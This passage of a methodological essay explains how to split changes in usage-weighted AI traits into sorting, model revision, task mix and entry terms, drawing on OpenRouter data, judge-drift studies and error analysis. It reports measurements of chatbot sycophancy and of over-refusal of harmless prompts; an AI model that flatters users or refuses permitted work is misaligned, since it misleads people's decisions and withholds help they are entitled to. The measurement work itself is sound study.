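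Subtracting a constant takes less work than rescoring everything, but it works only if the new judge's scores are off by the same amount on every answer. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, using research proposals and three pairs of open-weight judges. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, and most of the change was a uniform shift. The newer Gemma judge scored higher or lower than the older one depending on the quality of the proposal, so no single correction would work. When scoring flattery, a judge like this could overrate one family and underrate another. The sorting term would then also be wrong if the analyst used final rates.

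The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote comments specific to each one. No correction can recover differences that the scores no longer contain, so Zhang and Yang advise against using such a judge. They suggest a trial of about 200 calls to find out which problem a new judge has. The trial should use the same kind of answers as the real study, because the Mistral judge that failed on the proposals could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

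A judge can also change without the analyst switching versions. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge began to label answers differently between scoring rounds, which the researchers noticed when they had it rescore 150 answers a day later. A Claude judge that rescored the same 150 repeated 95.3% of its earlier decisions on whether an answer endorsed the prompt's claim. The researchers then kept to one Gemini version and rescored answers from before and after the change in one batch on the same day. They did not do this for every comparison, so some of their Gemini results still mix the judge's change with the effect they were studying.

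*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a continuous check for this problem. The judge regularly rescores a fixed set of answers that humans have already labelled, and if the gap between its scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with a newer one, the method identified the cause in all 60 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new observation, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

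### Updates under an unchanged name

An unannounced update to the tested model also rightly counts in the within-lineage term, because users get different answers. The analyst may skip the second round of testing because the model's name has stayed the same. Sending the same prompts again and scoring both sets of answers with one judge shows how the model has changed. To check whether the judge has changed, the analyst can rescore the old answers alone.

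*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine AI companies disclose about such changes. DeepSeek's API, for example, has offered the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, while the model behind it has gone through several versions. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently points to. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one in its published safety tests. A company can also change the system prompt, a safety filter or the routing without changing the weights.

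The previous section used D's score at launch in place of its missing initial flattery rate. This substitution is safe only if the analyst tested D at launch or can still access a fixed version of it.

Some changes are cheap to detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single token and compares, over time, the probabilities the model assigns to the possible tokens. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking hourly costs about 14 cents a year. The researchers monitored 189 API endpoints for more than four months and detected 37 changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which different hosts may run differently. The method cannot show whether a model has become more flattering, but analysts can repeat the full test when it detects a change.

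### How much families differ

The sorting term is zero if all families behave alike, as the covariance form of the Price equation implies. More generally, its size can be at most

(fraction of use that moves between families) × (highest rate − lowest rate)

If a tenth of all use moves between families whose rates lie within five percentage points of each other, sorting can change the mean by at most half a point. An analyst can therefore tell from the scores alone whether a large sorting term is possible.

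Refusals can be measured in every model. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts and complied with harmful ones. On one benchmark, the refusal rate for harmless prompts ranged from under 1% to 40.7%. They conclude that behaviour varies less within model families than between them. If they are right, a family's past behaviour is a fair guide to its next release, and a user who wants fewer refusals has to change families.

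However, their evidence on model generations is limited, because the statistical comparison covers only three generations each of Llama and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters.

| Refusals of harmless prompts about social groups | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (2, 3, 3.1) | 6.6% | 17.1% | 8.6% |
| Qwen (1.5, 2, 2.5) | 3.2% | 2.7% | 3.3% |

Qwen's rate was steady, but Llama's more than doubled and then halved. Llama's range of 10.5 percentage points is larger than the 7.7-point gap between the two family averages. The difference between families was not statistically significant for refusals (p = 0.07) or harmful compliance (p = 0.14), which is unsurprising with six models.

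In a market made up of only Qwen and Llama models, revisions could easily change the refusal rate more than shifts in usage. If a tenth of all use moved from Qwen to Llama, and each family refused at its average rate, the overall refusal rate would rise by about 0.8 percentage points. If Llama had half of all use, the revision from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 would lower the overall rate by 4.2 points.

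The audit also shows that some traits are much easier to score than others. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different families, which put Llama 3.1's refusal rate at 8.6% and 8.7%. Across all models, the correlation between the two judges' rates was 0.99 for refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. Llama 3.1's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other, so a change of judge could look like a tenfold increase in harmful answers.

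### Models on offer and models in use

The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann made the largest comparison of sycophancy across models over time in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They wrote two opening messages for each of 30 decision problems, such as how much of $1,000 to put into a stock fund. The user leans opposite ways in the two messages. They sent all 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, and an AI judge counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each first reply. Their main measure is the share of arguments that support that leaning.

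All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. The few oldest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend by release date since 2024 (an estimated fall of 0.24 percentage points a year, p = 0.766). Ratings of how much the replies flattered or agreed with the user showed no significant trend either.

This comparison counts each model once, however many people use it, so the trend doesn't measure change in the usage-weighted mean. Suppose developers release ten models in each of two years, and each year half of them score 55% for sycophancy and half score 65%. The trend is flat, but if nearly everyone uses a 55% model in the first year and a 65% model in the second, the sycophancy people encounter rises by about ten points.

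A flat trend does not show that the within-lineage term is zero either. The trend pools models from all 17 companies, so newcomers with less sycophantic models could hide an increase in every established family. To use these scores in a decomposition, an analyst would have to group the models into families and obtain usage shares for two dates.

Conlon and Schwardmann also changed judges partway through, using Claude Sonnet 4 until its retirement and Sonnet 4.5 for models they added after April 2026. The same version change was one of the five that shifted essay grades in Sunkavalli's study. A judge's severity probably affects argument counts less than essay grades, but if the later additions are mostly recent releases, even a small shift could create or hide a trend. Rescoring the earlier models' answers with Sonnet 4.5 would show whether it did.

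The same paper offers some guidance on which aspect of sycophancy to measure. In its main experiment, about 1,500 Americans worked through the decision problems, some of them after a chat with an AI. On average, the advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together, but less so when the chatbot was more sycophantic. The share of supporting arguments predicted this effect best and flattering language predicted it least, so an analyst who cares about people's decisions should measure the share of supporting arguments.

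Participants also compared a more sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one, without knowing which was which. Both ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, but the more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help users feel confident in what they were already leaning towards. On a five-point scale, participants rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, compared with an overall average of 65%. The evidence for this last difference is weak (p < 0.10), although the choice had real consequences for some participants.

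If people chose chatbots this way in the market, a more sycophantic family would lose a little share and the sorting term would be slightly negative. But these conversations lasted about three minutes, while some of the people who asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o had used it for months and liked its warmth. Other differences between models mattered more than sycophancy, as participants were 5.6 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than GPT-4o.

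### The mix of tasks

How often a model flatters people also depends on what they use it for. Suppose a model flatters in 10% of coding chats and 50% of advice chats. If each kind of chat makes up half of its use, it flatters in 30% of all chats. If coding then grows to four fifths of its use, the figure drops to 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 50% = 18%, even though nobody has revised the model.

A fixed test with equal numbers of coding and advice prompts would give 30% both times, correctly showing that the model had not changed, even though its users now encounter a rate of 18%. An analyst can get both figures by scoring each task separately on fixed prompts and then weighting the scores by each period's mix of tasks.

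Let m be a task's share of a family's use and y the family's flattery rate on that task. The change in the usage-weighted mean then has three parts:

Δz̄ = Σ Δq·z + Σ q′·(Σ Δm·y) + Σ q′·(Σ m′·Δy)

The inner sums run over tasks. The first term is sorting between families, the second is the task-mix term, and the third is the effect of revisions on the same tasks. The algebra is the same as for models within families, with tasks in place of models.

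In a hypothetical market of two model families, family A attracts programmers while its developer makes it more flattering when it gives advice. Family B does not change.

| | Family A, before → after | Family B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all use | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.40 |
| Coding as a share of the family's use | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Flattery rate in coding chats | 10% → 10% | 15% → 15% |
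| Flattery rate in advice chats | 50% → 60% | 25% → 25% |
| Overall flattery rate | 30% → 20% | 20% → 20% |

Average flattery falls from 25% to 20%. The two-term formula gives +0.010 for sorting and −0.060 for within-lineage change. The three-part formula splits the −0.060 into −0.072 for the task mix and +0.012 for the revision. The revision therefore made flattery worse, even though the two-term result looks like a success for A's developer.

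The sorting term still needs care. A flatters more than B overall, so A's growth counts as a move toward flattery. But A gained coding chats, where it is the less flattering of the two, and its share of advice chats fell from 50% to 37.5%. For both tasks, use moved toward the family that flatters less. The formula shows this if the analyst puts tasks at the top level and families below them:

Δz̄ = Σ ΔM·Y + Σ M′·(Σ Δr·y) + Σ M′·(Σ r′·Δy)

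Here M is a task's share of all use, Y is the average flattery rate on that task, and r is a family's share of the task. The inner sums now run over families.

| Source of change | Families at the top | Tasks at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting between families | +0.010 | −0.017 |
| Task mix | −0.072 | −0.045 |
| Revisions | +0.012 | +0.012 |
| Total | −0.050 | −0.050 |

The effect of revisions is the same in both columns, but the effect of sorting changes sign. Putting tasks at the top is better for testing whether people moved to less flattering models for the same job, because growth in coding is then not counted as a change in their choice of chatbot. However, it requires each family's share of every task, not just one usage figure per family.

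Al Hasan and Biswas corrected for a similar problem in their refusal audit. Some social groups appear more often than others in a benchmark's toxic prompts, which models refuse more often, so raw refusal rates can exaggerate a model's sensitivity to those groups. The researchers recalculated each group's rate as if it had the benchmark's overall mix of toxic and harmless prompts. This changed rates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama 3 and 2.16 for the European model Teuken. An analyst can compare chatbot families in the same way, by giving them all one standard mix of tasks.

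The result depends on how finely the analyst divides the tasks. "Advice" may include both tax questions and relationship problems, and a model may flatter users far more when discussing relationships. If flattery rates come from real conversations, a shift from tax to relationships within the advice category will look like the effect of a model revision. If the rates come from fixed prompts, the shift will not change them, even though users encounter more flattery. Splitting the category solves both problems if the usage data are equally detailed.

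## Finding usage shares in published data

Outsiders can test a model by sending it prompts, but to measure its share of use they need data from someone who handles the traffic. Each developer can count the use of its own models, but calculating a share also requires counts for rival models in the same unit. Most research therefore relies on OpenRouter, the marketplace in Fradkin's study, which counts the use of many companies' models.

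### What OpenRouter publishes

OpenRouter's *Data API* provides daily token counts since January 2025 for the 50 most used models, plus a combined total for the rest. It lists dated versions separately, such as the GPT-4o of 13 May 2024, so an analyst can group them into lineages under any of the definitions in the section on model families.

Some changes in this list are not real changes in use. A model that drops out of the top 50 is counted under "other" models, which makes it look as if its developer had retired it. Companies also sometimes test a model under a false name before its release. For example, "Optimus Alpha" was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). Treating the two names as separate models would create a false exit and a false entry.

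Token counts are also hard to compare between companies, because each has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each account for half of all tokens, and one model's developer switches to a tokenizer that produces 20% more tokens from the same text. That model's share rises to 1.2/2.2, or 54.5%, even though nobody uses it more than before.

The public counts leave out private models and requests made under a "zero data retention" setting. If firms with sensitive data prefer certain models, those models have a larger share of the platform's traffic than the rankings show.

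In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. The researchers work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that helped fund OpenRouter. They had metadata on each request, such as the model, the time and the number of tokens, but not the text. In an average week, proprietary models from outside China processed about 70% of tokens, Chinese open-weight models 13% and other open-weight models 14%. The rest presumably went to proprietary Chinese models.

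A decomposition needs the shares at the start and end of the period, so these averages can't be used for one. Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

The study also has task labels, which the formula for the mix of tasks requires. OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The labels are consistent only from May 2025. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters, which in a long coding session may contain only standing instructions. OpenRouter now publishes each task's share of requests and tokens, along with the leading models for that task. These figures cover only the latest seven days, so an analyst comparing two periods has to save them every week.

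### Whose use each source records

Aubakirova and her co-authors call OpenRouter a "representative lens" on how people use language models. Other researchers who use its data are more cautious. Demirer and colleagues describe its customers as mainly app developers and disproportionately young companies, with programming accounting for nearly half of recent tokens. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* adds that the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and model developers' own consumer products. Conversations in the ChatGPT app, for example, do not appear in OpenRouter's counts.

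The platform is also small. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put it at just under 1% of the market for inference (running trained models for customers). Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, estimate that by May 2026 the platform handled about 2% of the world's tokens, or 100 trillion a month out of 5 to 7 quadrillion.

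Nagle and Yue suspect that OpenRouter's customers use open-weight models more than other buyers do, because they chose a platform that makes it easy to switch models. But OpenRouter's data exclude the use of open-weight models that people run on their own machines and of closed models that security-conscious firms buy directly from the developer, so the data could overstate or understate the overall open-weight share.

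Demirer and colleagues compared OpenRouter data with records from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, whose customers probably include more established businesses. The records cover each firm's daily token use on each model from July 2023 to June 2025. Azure did not offer Anthropic's models at the time, so a firm that moved its work to Claude would appear to use less AI.

Demirer and colleagues describe surveys as almost the only earlier evidence on firms, but their Azure records show why surveys can misstate usage shares. The proportion of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50% over the two years, but one model still accounted for over 90% of use at most of those firms. Suppose 100 firms of equal size all use model A, and half of them also send 5% of their requests to model B. A survey that asks which models each firm uses would give B a third of all mentions,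 although B receives only 2.5% of requests.

Surveys can at least help estimate the size of the market, though not precisely. Nagle and Yue estimated it at $35 billion for 2025 from a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, $43 billion from Google's published token volumes and $60 billion from OpenAI's estimated API revenue.

Company totals cover the consumers missing from OpenRouter's data. According to *The Inference Bottleneck (2026)*, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and OpenAI had 50 million paying subscribers. That is about one subscriber for every eighteen users, close to the hypothetical one in twenty in the GPT-4o example above. But a total for ChatGPT does not show which users got which model.

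User totals don't give each product's share of use, because many people use more than one product. Suppose that of 100 people, 40 use only chatbot A, 20 use only B, and 40 use both, and that everyone sends the same number of messages. A has 80 users and B has 60, but A's share of messages could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how the people who use both divide their messages.

Developers also publish studies of how people use their own products. For example, Anthropic's Economic Index classifies about a million Claude conversations. Such reports can show the mix of tasks within one model family, but not that family's share of the market.

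Hugging Face publishes download counts for open-weight models, but these are a poor measure of use. One copy may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and an automated system may download the same files repeatedly. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses sampled request logs from AI Ping, a service that passes requests to companies that host open-weight models. About 89% of these requests came from within China.

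| Source | What it counts | Level | How often | Whose use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter's rankings | Tokens | Dated version, top 50 only | Daily since January 2025 | Public traffic on one marketplace |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Tokens | Model, developer, task | Weekly, mostly November 2024 to November 2025 | The same marketplace |
| Borri and colleagues (under licence) | Requests, tokens, dollars | Account and version | Daily, January 2024 to April 2026 | The same marketplace |
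| Azure records of Demirer and colleagues | Tokens | Firm and model | Daily, July 2023 to June 2025 | Some of Azure's business customers |
| AI Ping logs of Li and colleagues | Requests | Open-weight model and host | One quarter, late 2025 | Mostly customers in China |
| Company totals | Users | Whole product | Occasionally | Everyone who uses the product |
| Developers' usage reports | Conversations | Task within one company's products | Occasionally | A sample of the company's users |
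| Business surveys | Firms or spending | Usually the developer or AI in general | Varies | Firms that respond |
| Hugging Face downloads | Downloads | Open-weight model | Continuously | Anyone who fetches the files, including machines |

### Requests, tokens, users or dollars

Requests are the right weight for a trait that the analyst scores once per reply. Suppose two models handle 100 requests each, but the second writes nine times as many tokens, giving it half of the requests and 90% of the tokens. If the first flatters the user in 60% of its replies and the second in 20%, the usage-weighted mean is 40% by requests and 24% by tokens. The mean by requests matches the actual share of flattering replies, which is 80 out of 200.

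Tokens suit a trait measured per word, such as how often a model writes "delve". The analyst should count only the tokens that the model wrote, but OpenRouter's public totals also include the prompts. The gap between the two counts has grown with the use of agents, which call external tools and work through a task in many steps, often resending the same instructions and documents at each step. Borri and his co-authors found that by April 2026 about half of OpenRouter's tokens came from requests in which the model called a tool. Repeated input that the provider had stored from earlier requests had also grown to between two fifths and a half of all tokens.

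Agents distort request counts too, because an agent may send dozens of requests for a task that a person would give a chatbot in one message. An analyst who wants to know how much flattery people receive should leave out agent requests if the data allow it.

Counting users measures what the typical person encounters, because someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who chats all day. Spending is the best weight for studying developers' incentives, since it shows which behaviour customers pay for.

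Usage shares depend heavily on whether they are measured in requests, tokens or dollars. In the week of 13 April 2026, closed models had 54.8% of OpenRouter's requests, 51.6% of its tokens and 84.7% of its dollars, according to Borri and colleagues. The gap between measures can be even larger for a single company. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030 (2026)* puts Anthropic at about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens but 42% of its revenue in late May.

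Market shares measured in tokens and in dollars can also show opposite trends. Borri and colleagues calculated a standard index of concentration, the sum of the squared market shares, for the developers on OpenRouter. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the index fell by 26% using token shares and rose by 72% using dollar shares.

To illustrate the effect on a sorting term, suppose the refusal rate of closed models is always ten percentage points higher than that of open-weight models. Nagle and Yue found that closed models averaged 79% of tokens and 96% of revenue from May to September 2025. By mid-April 2026, these shares had fallen to 52% and 85%. The shift lowers the average refusal rate by about 2.8 points if models are weighted by tokens, but only 1.1 points if they are weighted by revenue. Part of that gap may arise because Nagle and Yue estimated revenue from list prices, while Borri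 and colleagues had the amounts customers paid.

### The American laboratories' falling share

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates the share of OpenRouter's traffic that went to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | The four laboratories' closed models | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
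| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four laboratories' share of usage fell by 39 percentage points in six months even though use of their models nearly tripled, because use of all other models rose almost sixteenfold.

If January's customers doubled their use by July and kept the same mix of models, they would account for 15 trillion tokens a week, with 9.2 trillion going to the four laboratories. New customers would account for the other 43 trillion and send only 9% of it to the four laboratories, which gives Taboga's overall share of 23%. A fixed set of customers who gave nearly all their additional work to cheaper models could produce the same total and the same sorting term.

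There is some evidence that who uses the platform has changed, or at least what they use it for. Weekly traffic in mid-April was 15.6 trillion tokens, about a quarter of July's level. Accounts also come and go quickly. Borri and colleagues followed accounts from the week they first used a model from one of five large developers, and only 6% to 13% were still using that developer's models in the twelfth week.

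App makers replace the models inside existing products. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* uses data on 277 applications to split the fall in a leading version's share into the change in its share within each application and the change in the applications' relative sizes. Over the first half-year, the change within applications accounted for 116% of the fall. The change in sizes accounted for −16%, because applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest.

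That result is evidence against the idea that old models decline only because the products built on them decline. It does not explain why the four laboratories lost share, because a newer version from the same laboratory can replace an older one.

Longer prompts and replies cannot be the whole explanation either. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* reports that models costing less than a dollar per million input tokens rose from 18% of requests in January 2026 to 41% by June. It also states that Chinese open-weight models passed half of all tokens in early 2026, which is harder to accept. Borri and colleagues put the share for all open-weight models at 48.4% in mid-April, so either the Chinese share peaked before then or the two figures cover different traffic.

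Records for individual accounts could settle much of this. An analyst would calculate the four laboratories' share separately for accounts that were active in both months, joined or left, just as the formula for new and retired models separates families. The licensed data of Borri and colleagues have the necessary detail but stop in April 2026. Until someone does this for later months, the fall to 23% describes OpenRouter's traffic and is not evidence that people who chat with ChatGPT or Claude have moved to Chinese models.

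### Old versions and different hosts

The newest version of a model family may account for only part of the family's use. In the AI Ping logs, DeepSeek-V3/R1 still received more requests than any other model in late 2025, although DeepSeek had since released V3.1 and V3.2. Qwen2.5-72B also remained in use after Alibaba released later Qwen models. Li and colleagues suggest that companies keep a version once they have tested it thoroughly in their own products. They caution that figures for a single quarter cannot show how fast customers were switching versions.

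Leading versions on OpenRouter lose revenue share much faster, typically half of it within twelve weeks of the launch period, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. The pace depends on the task. A leading version's share of programming tokens halves in nine weeks and its share of role-play tokens in about seven months, while its share of translation tokens does not fall during the first year.

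An analyst who tests only the newest version can get a model family's score wrong. If the new version gives flattering answers to 30% of prompts and the old one to 50%, and the old one still handles 40% of requests, the family's rate is 38%, not the 30% the analyst would report.

Open-weight models raise a further problem because many companies can host the same model. Of the 29 hosts that AI Ping listed, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices for popular models were mostly close to the official ones, but hosts differed widely in speed, in how much text they accepted at once and in how they reported errors. Hosts can compress a model's weights, alter prompts or add safety filters, any of which might change its answers. Li and colleagues did not test whether answers differed between hosts.

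If a model behaves differently on different hosts, its family's trait score can change without a new version. Suppose a model flatters on 30% of prompts at host X and on 40% at host Y, because Y adds its own system prompt. If X's share of the model's requests falls from 80% to 50%, with Y serving the rest, the model's average flattery rate rises from 32% to 35%.

Such a move may happen without users choosing it. Nagle and Yue explain that OpenRouter by default spreads requests for a model across hosts according to price, so a price cut by Y could be enough to cause the move. Since April 2025, OpenRouter's model pages have shown token counts for each model's ten largest hosts, and Demirer and colleagues collected these counts. An analyst can use them to decide which hosts to test and how to weight their scores.

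### Decompositions that public data allow

An analyst can already do most of the calculation for OpenRouter's own public traffic. The dated versions let the analyst separate shifts between developers from shifts between one developer's models, and identify most entries and exits. Test scores from APIs suit this traffic because OpenRouter's customers reach the models through an API. The analyst doesn't need to test every model, since the 49% for which Demirer and colleagues found benchmark scores processed 87% of the platform's tokens.

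Capability is the easiest trait to study over past years because the benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis has long published scores for a wide range of models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* combines such scores with OpenRouter's weekly figures for 358 model versions, from February 2024 to October 2026. It finds that the token-weighted mean capability of paid versions rose by 0.84 to 1.20 standard deviations a year, depending on the task.

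This is a usage-weighted mean as defined here. The study treats each version's capability as fixed, so the whole rise comes from usage shifting between versions, including to new ones. To divide the rise into sorting, within-lineage change, entry and exit, an analyst would have to group the versions by developer or named family and apply the formulas.

Flattery and refusals are harder to measure in past versions. The same study examined the retirement schedules of four developers and found that they stop serving a version after a median of 16 months. An analyst who starts in December 2026 can therefore no longer test many of the closed versions from the first half of 2025, and would need answers that earlier researchers had stored. Open-weight versions remain testable as long as someone keeps the files.

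Published data give only a partial split of usage by task. OpenRouter's weekly figures list only the leading models for each task, and they come from a small sample. They could be enough to compare the largest model families in programming, where traffic is high, but probably not in health or law, which each account for under 1% of labelled tokens.

Analysts can learn very little from public data about usage shares in the apps that most of the public uses. User totals can show whether one product is growing faster than another, but an analyst who multiplied them by trait scores would have to assume that every user sends the same number of messages and that each product runs on a single model. Neither assumption holds for ChatGPT. Outsiders also cannot precisely estimate the separate line for provider-made moves.

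To close these gaps, developers would have to publish how many messages each version handled every week, broken down by task and by whether the user chose the model. Percentages would be enough to separate shifts between one company's models from revisions to them. Calculating the sorting term between companies also requires each company's total in a common unit, which developers may be less willing to disclose. Without those totals, an analyst can only calculate upper and lower limits for the missing shares.

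## Calculating the terms and their uncertainty

Once an analyst has trait scores and usage shares, the calculation takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet. Most of the work lies in the choices before it and the checks after it. The analyst should:

1. Fix the population (for example, all chat requests on one platform), the unit that counts as a lineage, the weight (requests, tokens, users or dollars), the trait and the two dates, and write these choices down before seeing any results.
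2. Build a table with one row per lineage, giving its share and trait score in each period, and mark the lineages that appear in only one period.
3. Compute the terms, using midpoint weights for the survivors and separate terms for entry and exit.
4. Check that each column of shares adds up to one, and that the terms add up to the change in the usage-weighted mean.
5. Repeat the calculation with the other formulas and at least one other definition of a family.
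6. Estimate the error in each term.
7. Report the terms, their errors, and the range of results across formulas and definitions.

The choice of dates can determine the result. Foster and colleagues report that the contribution of changes inside American factories was negative from 1977 to 1982, a period that ended in a slump, and large and positive from 1982 to 1987. An analyst who chose the dates after seeing the results could have supported either conclusion.

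### Standard errors in the three-family example

In the three-family market from the section on the Price equation, the sorting term was +0.04 and the within-lineage term was −0.09. Suppose each of the six flattery rates has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.03, the errors are independent, and the shares are exact. For a yes-or-no trait, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(z(1 − z)/n), where z is the measured rate and n is the number of independent prompts. A family that flatters on 40% of prompts therefore needs about 270 prompts for a standard error of 0.03.

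When independent errors of equal size are multiplied by weights and added up, the standard error of the sum is the size of one error times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In the sorting term, the weights are the changes in share, which are −0.20, +0.20 and 0:

0.03 × √(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.008

In the within-lineage term, the weights are the final shares, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. They multiply changes in flattery, and each change contains the errors of two scores, so its standard error is 0.03 × √2 = 0.042:

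0.042 × √(0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04) = 0.026

The within-lineage term is noisier than the sorting term because it counts every family at its full share and includes errors from both rounds of testing. The sorting term uses only the first round of scores, and only for families whose share changed. Family C did not change at all, yet it alone adds as much noise to the within-lineage term as the whole sorting term contains.

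| Version | Sorting | Within-lineage | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial traits, final shares (standard) | +0.040 ± 0.008 | −0.090 ± 0.026 | inside within-lineage |
| Final traits, initial shares | +0.020 ± 0.008 | −0.070 ± 0.026 | inside sorting |
| Initial traits, initial shares | +0.040 ± 0.008 | −0.070 ± 0.026 | −0.020 ± 0.012 |
| Midpoints of both | +0.030 ± 0.006 | −0.080 ± 0.025 | half in each |

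The spread between the rows does not come from chance, and more testing would not shrink it. A report should therefore list it next to the standard errors rather than merge the two.

The change in the mean is −0.05, with a standard error of 0.026. Its 95% interval, about two standard errors each way, runs from −0.101 to +0.001, which just includes zero. The intervals for the two standard terms both exclude zero, so the analyst can be more confident that users and developers changed flattery in opposite directions than that average flattery fell.

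Before testing, the analyst can also calculate the smallest effect the test could find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses the smallest change a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. Here that is 0.024 for sorting and 0.073 for within-lineage change. If revisions had lowered average flattery by five percentage points, the within-lineage test would have missed it about half the time.

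### Resampling the prompts

The errors are correlated if all the models answer the same prompts. Some prompts draw flattery from almost any model, and a test set that happens to contain many of them raises every score. This correlation makes the terms more precise, because adding the same amount to all six scores changes neither term. If the errors in every pair of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors fall to 0.006 for sorting and 0.018 for both the within-lineage term and the total. The interval for the total then excludes zero.

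With real data, the analyst can let a bootstrap find these correlations. It works as follows:

1. Draw prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Some prompts will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, take the answers of every model from both periods.
3. Calculate the flattery rates from this sample, then all the terms.
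4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each term is its 95% interval.

The second step uses the same draw of prompts for every model, so the calculation accounts for how the chance selection of prompts affects all their scores together. Drawing separate prompts for each model would treat the scores as independent and usually make the intervals too wide.

Miller regards the bootstrap as unnecessary for simple averages, and the analyst can skip it here too if the shares are exact and every model answered every prompt. The analyst then computes a sorting term for each prompt. The overall term is the average of these, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. The bootstrap is more useful when the shares also come from a sample. If each period's shares in the example came from 1,000 randomly chosen requests, the standard error of the sorting term would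 rise from 0.008 to 0.011. The analyst would then resample the requests as well, or the users if each sent many requests.

Resampling must keep related prompts together. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two traits, had a model produce six paraphrases of each question, and resampled each question with all its paraphrases. The similarity of answers to paraphrases of the same question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Miller found that for DROP, a test with several questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the grouping. The 60 opening messages in Conlon and Schwardmann's study of sycophancy come from 30 decision problems, so an analyst who reuses the messages should resample them by problem.

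Asking each prompt several times also reduces the variance. In an example of Miller's where prompts vary evenly in difficulty, two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from which prompts are in the test. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, just to reduce noise. A model that flatters 60% of the time on some prompt might do so every time at temperature zero, so the result would not match what its users encounter.

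How to calculate the interval depends on which prompts the analyst wants to draw conclusions about. NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes performance on the questions in a test from performance on the broader set of similar questions. Resampling prompts gives an interval for performance on the broader set. An analyst who cares only about the exact prompts used should keep them fixed and resample the repeated answers to each one.

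The rows for individual families also need care, because testing many of them makes a false finding more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation in which four equally good models answered the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. If none of twenty families was revised and their errors are independent, testing each at the 5% level has a 64% chance of showing at least one false revision. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The overall sorting and within-lineage terms need no correction for the number of families.

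### Errors from the judge

Adding prompts does not make an AI judge more accurate. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges rate the safety of 141 chatbot answers. Differences between the judges, including disagreements about particular answers and differences in how the wording of the instructions affected them, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. In this and a second application, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

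Kaplan found almost the opposite, with the judge accounting for only 2% to 16% of the variability. The two results are compatible because Kaplan had one judge score the same answers twice and looked at differences between models, while Messing compared different judges and looked at score levels. A decomposition also consists of differences, so if the same judge scores everything, its general severity cancels out, but leniency toward one model family does not. Repeating the whole calculation with a second and third judge would reveal that leniency.

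Even a judge that treats all families alike shrinks the terms. Let a be the fraction of flattering replies that the judge labels correctly, and b the fraction of other replies that it labels correctly. A formula in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, then gives

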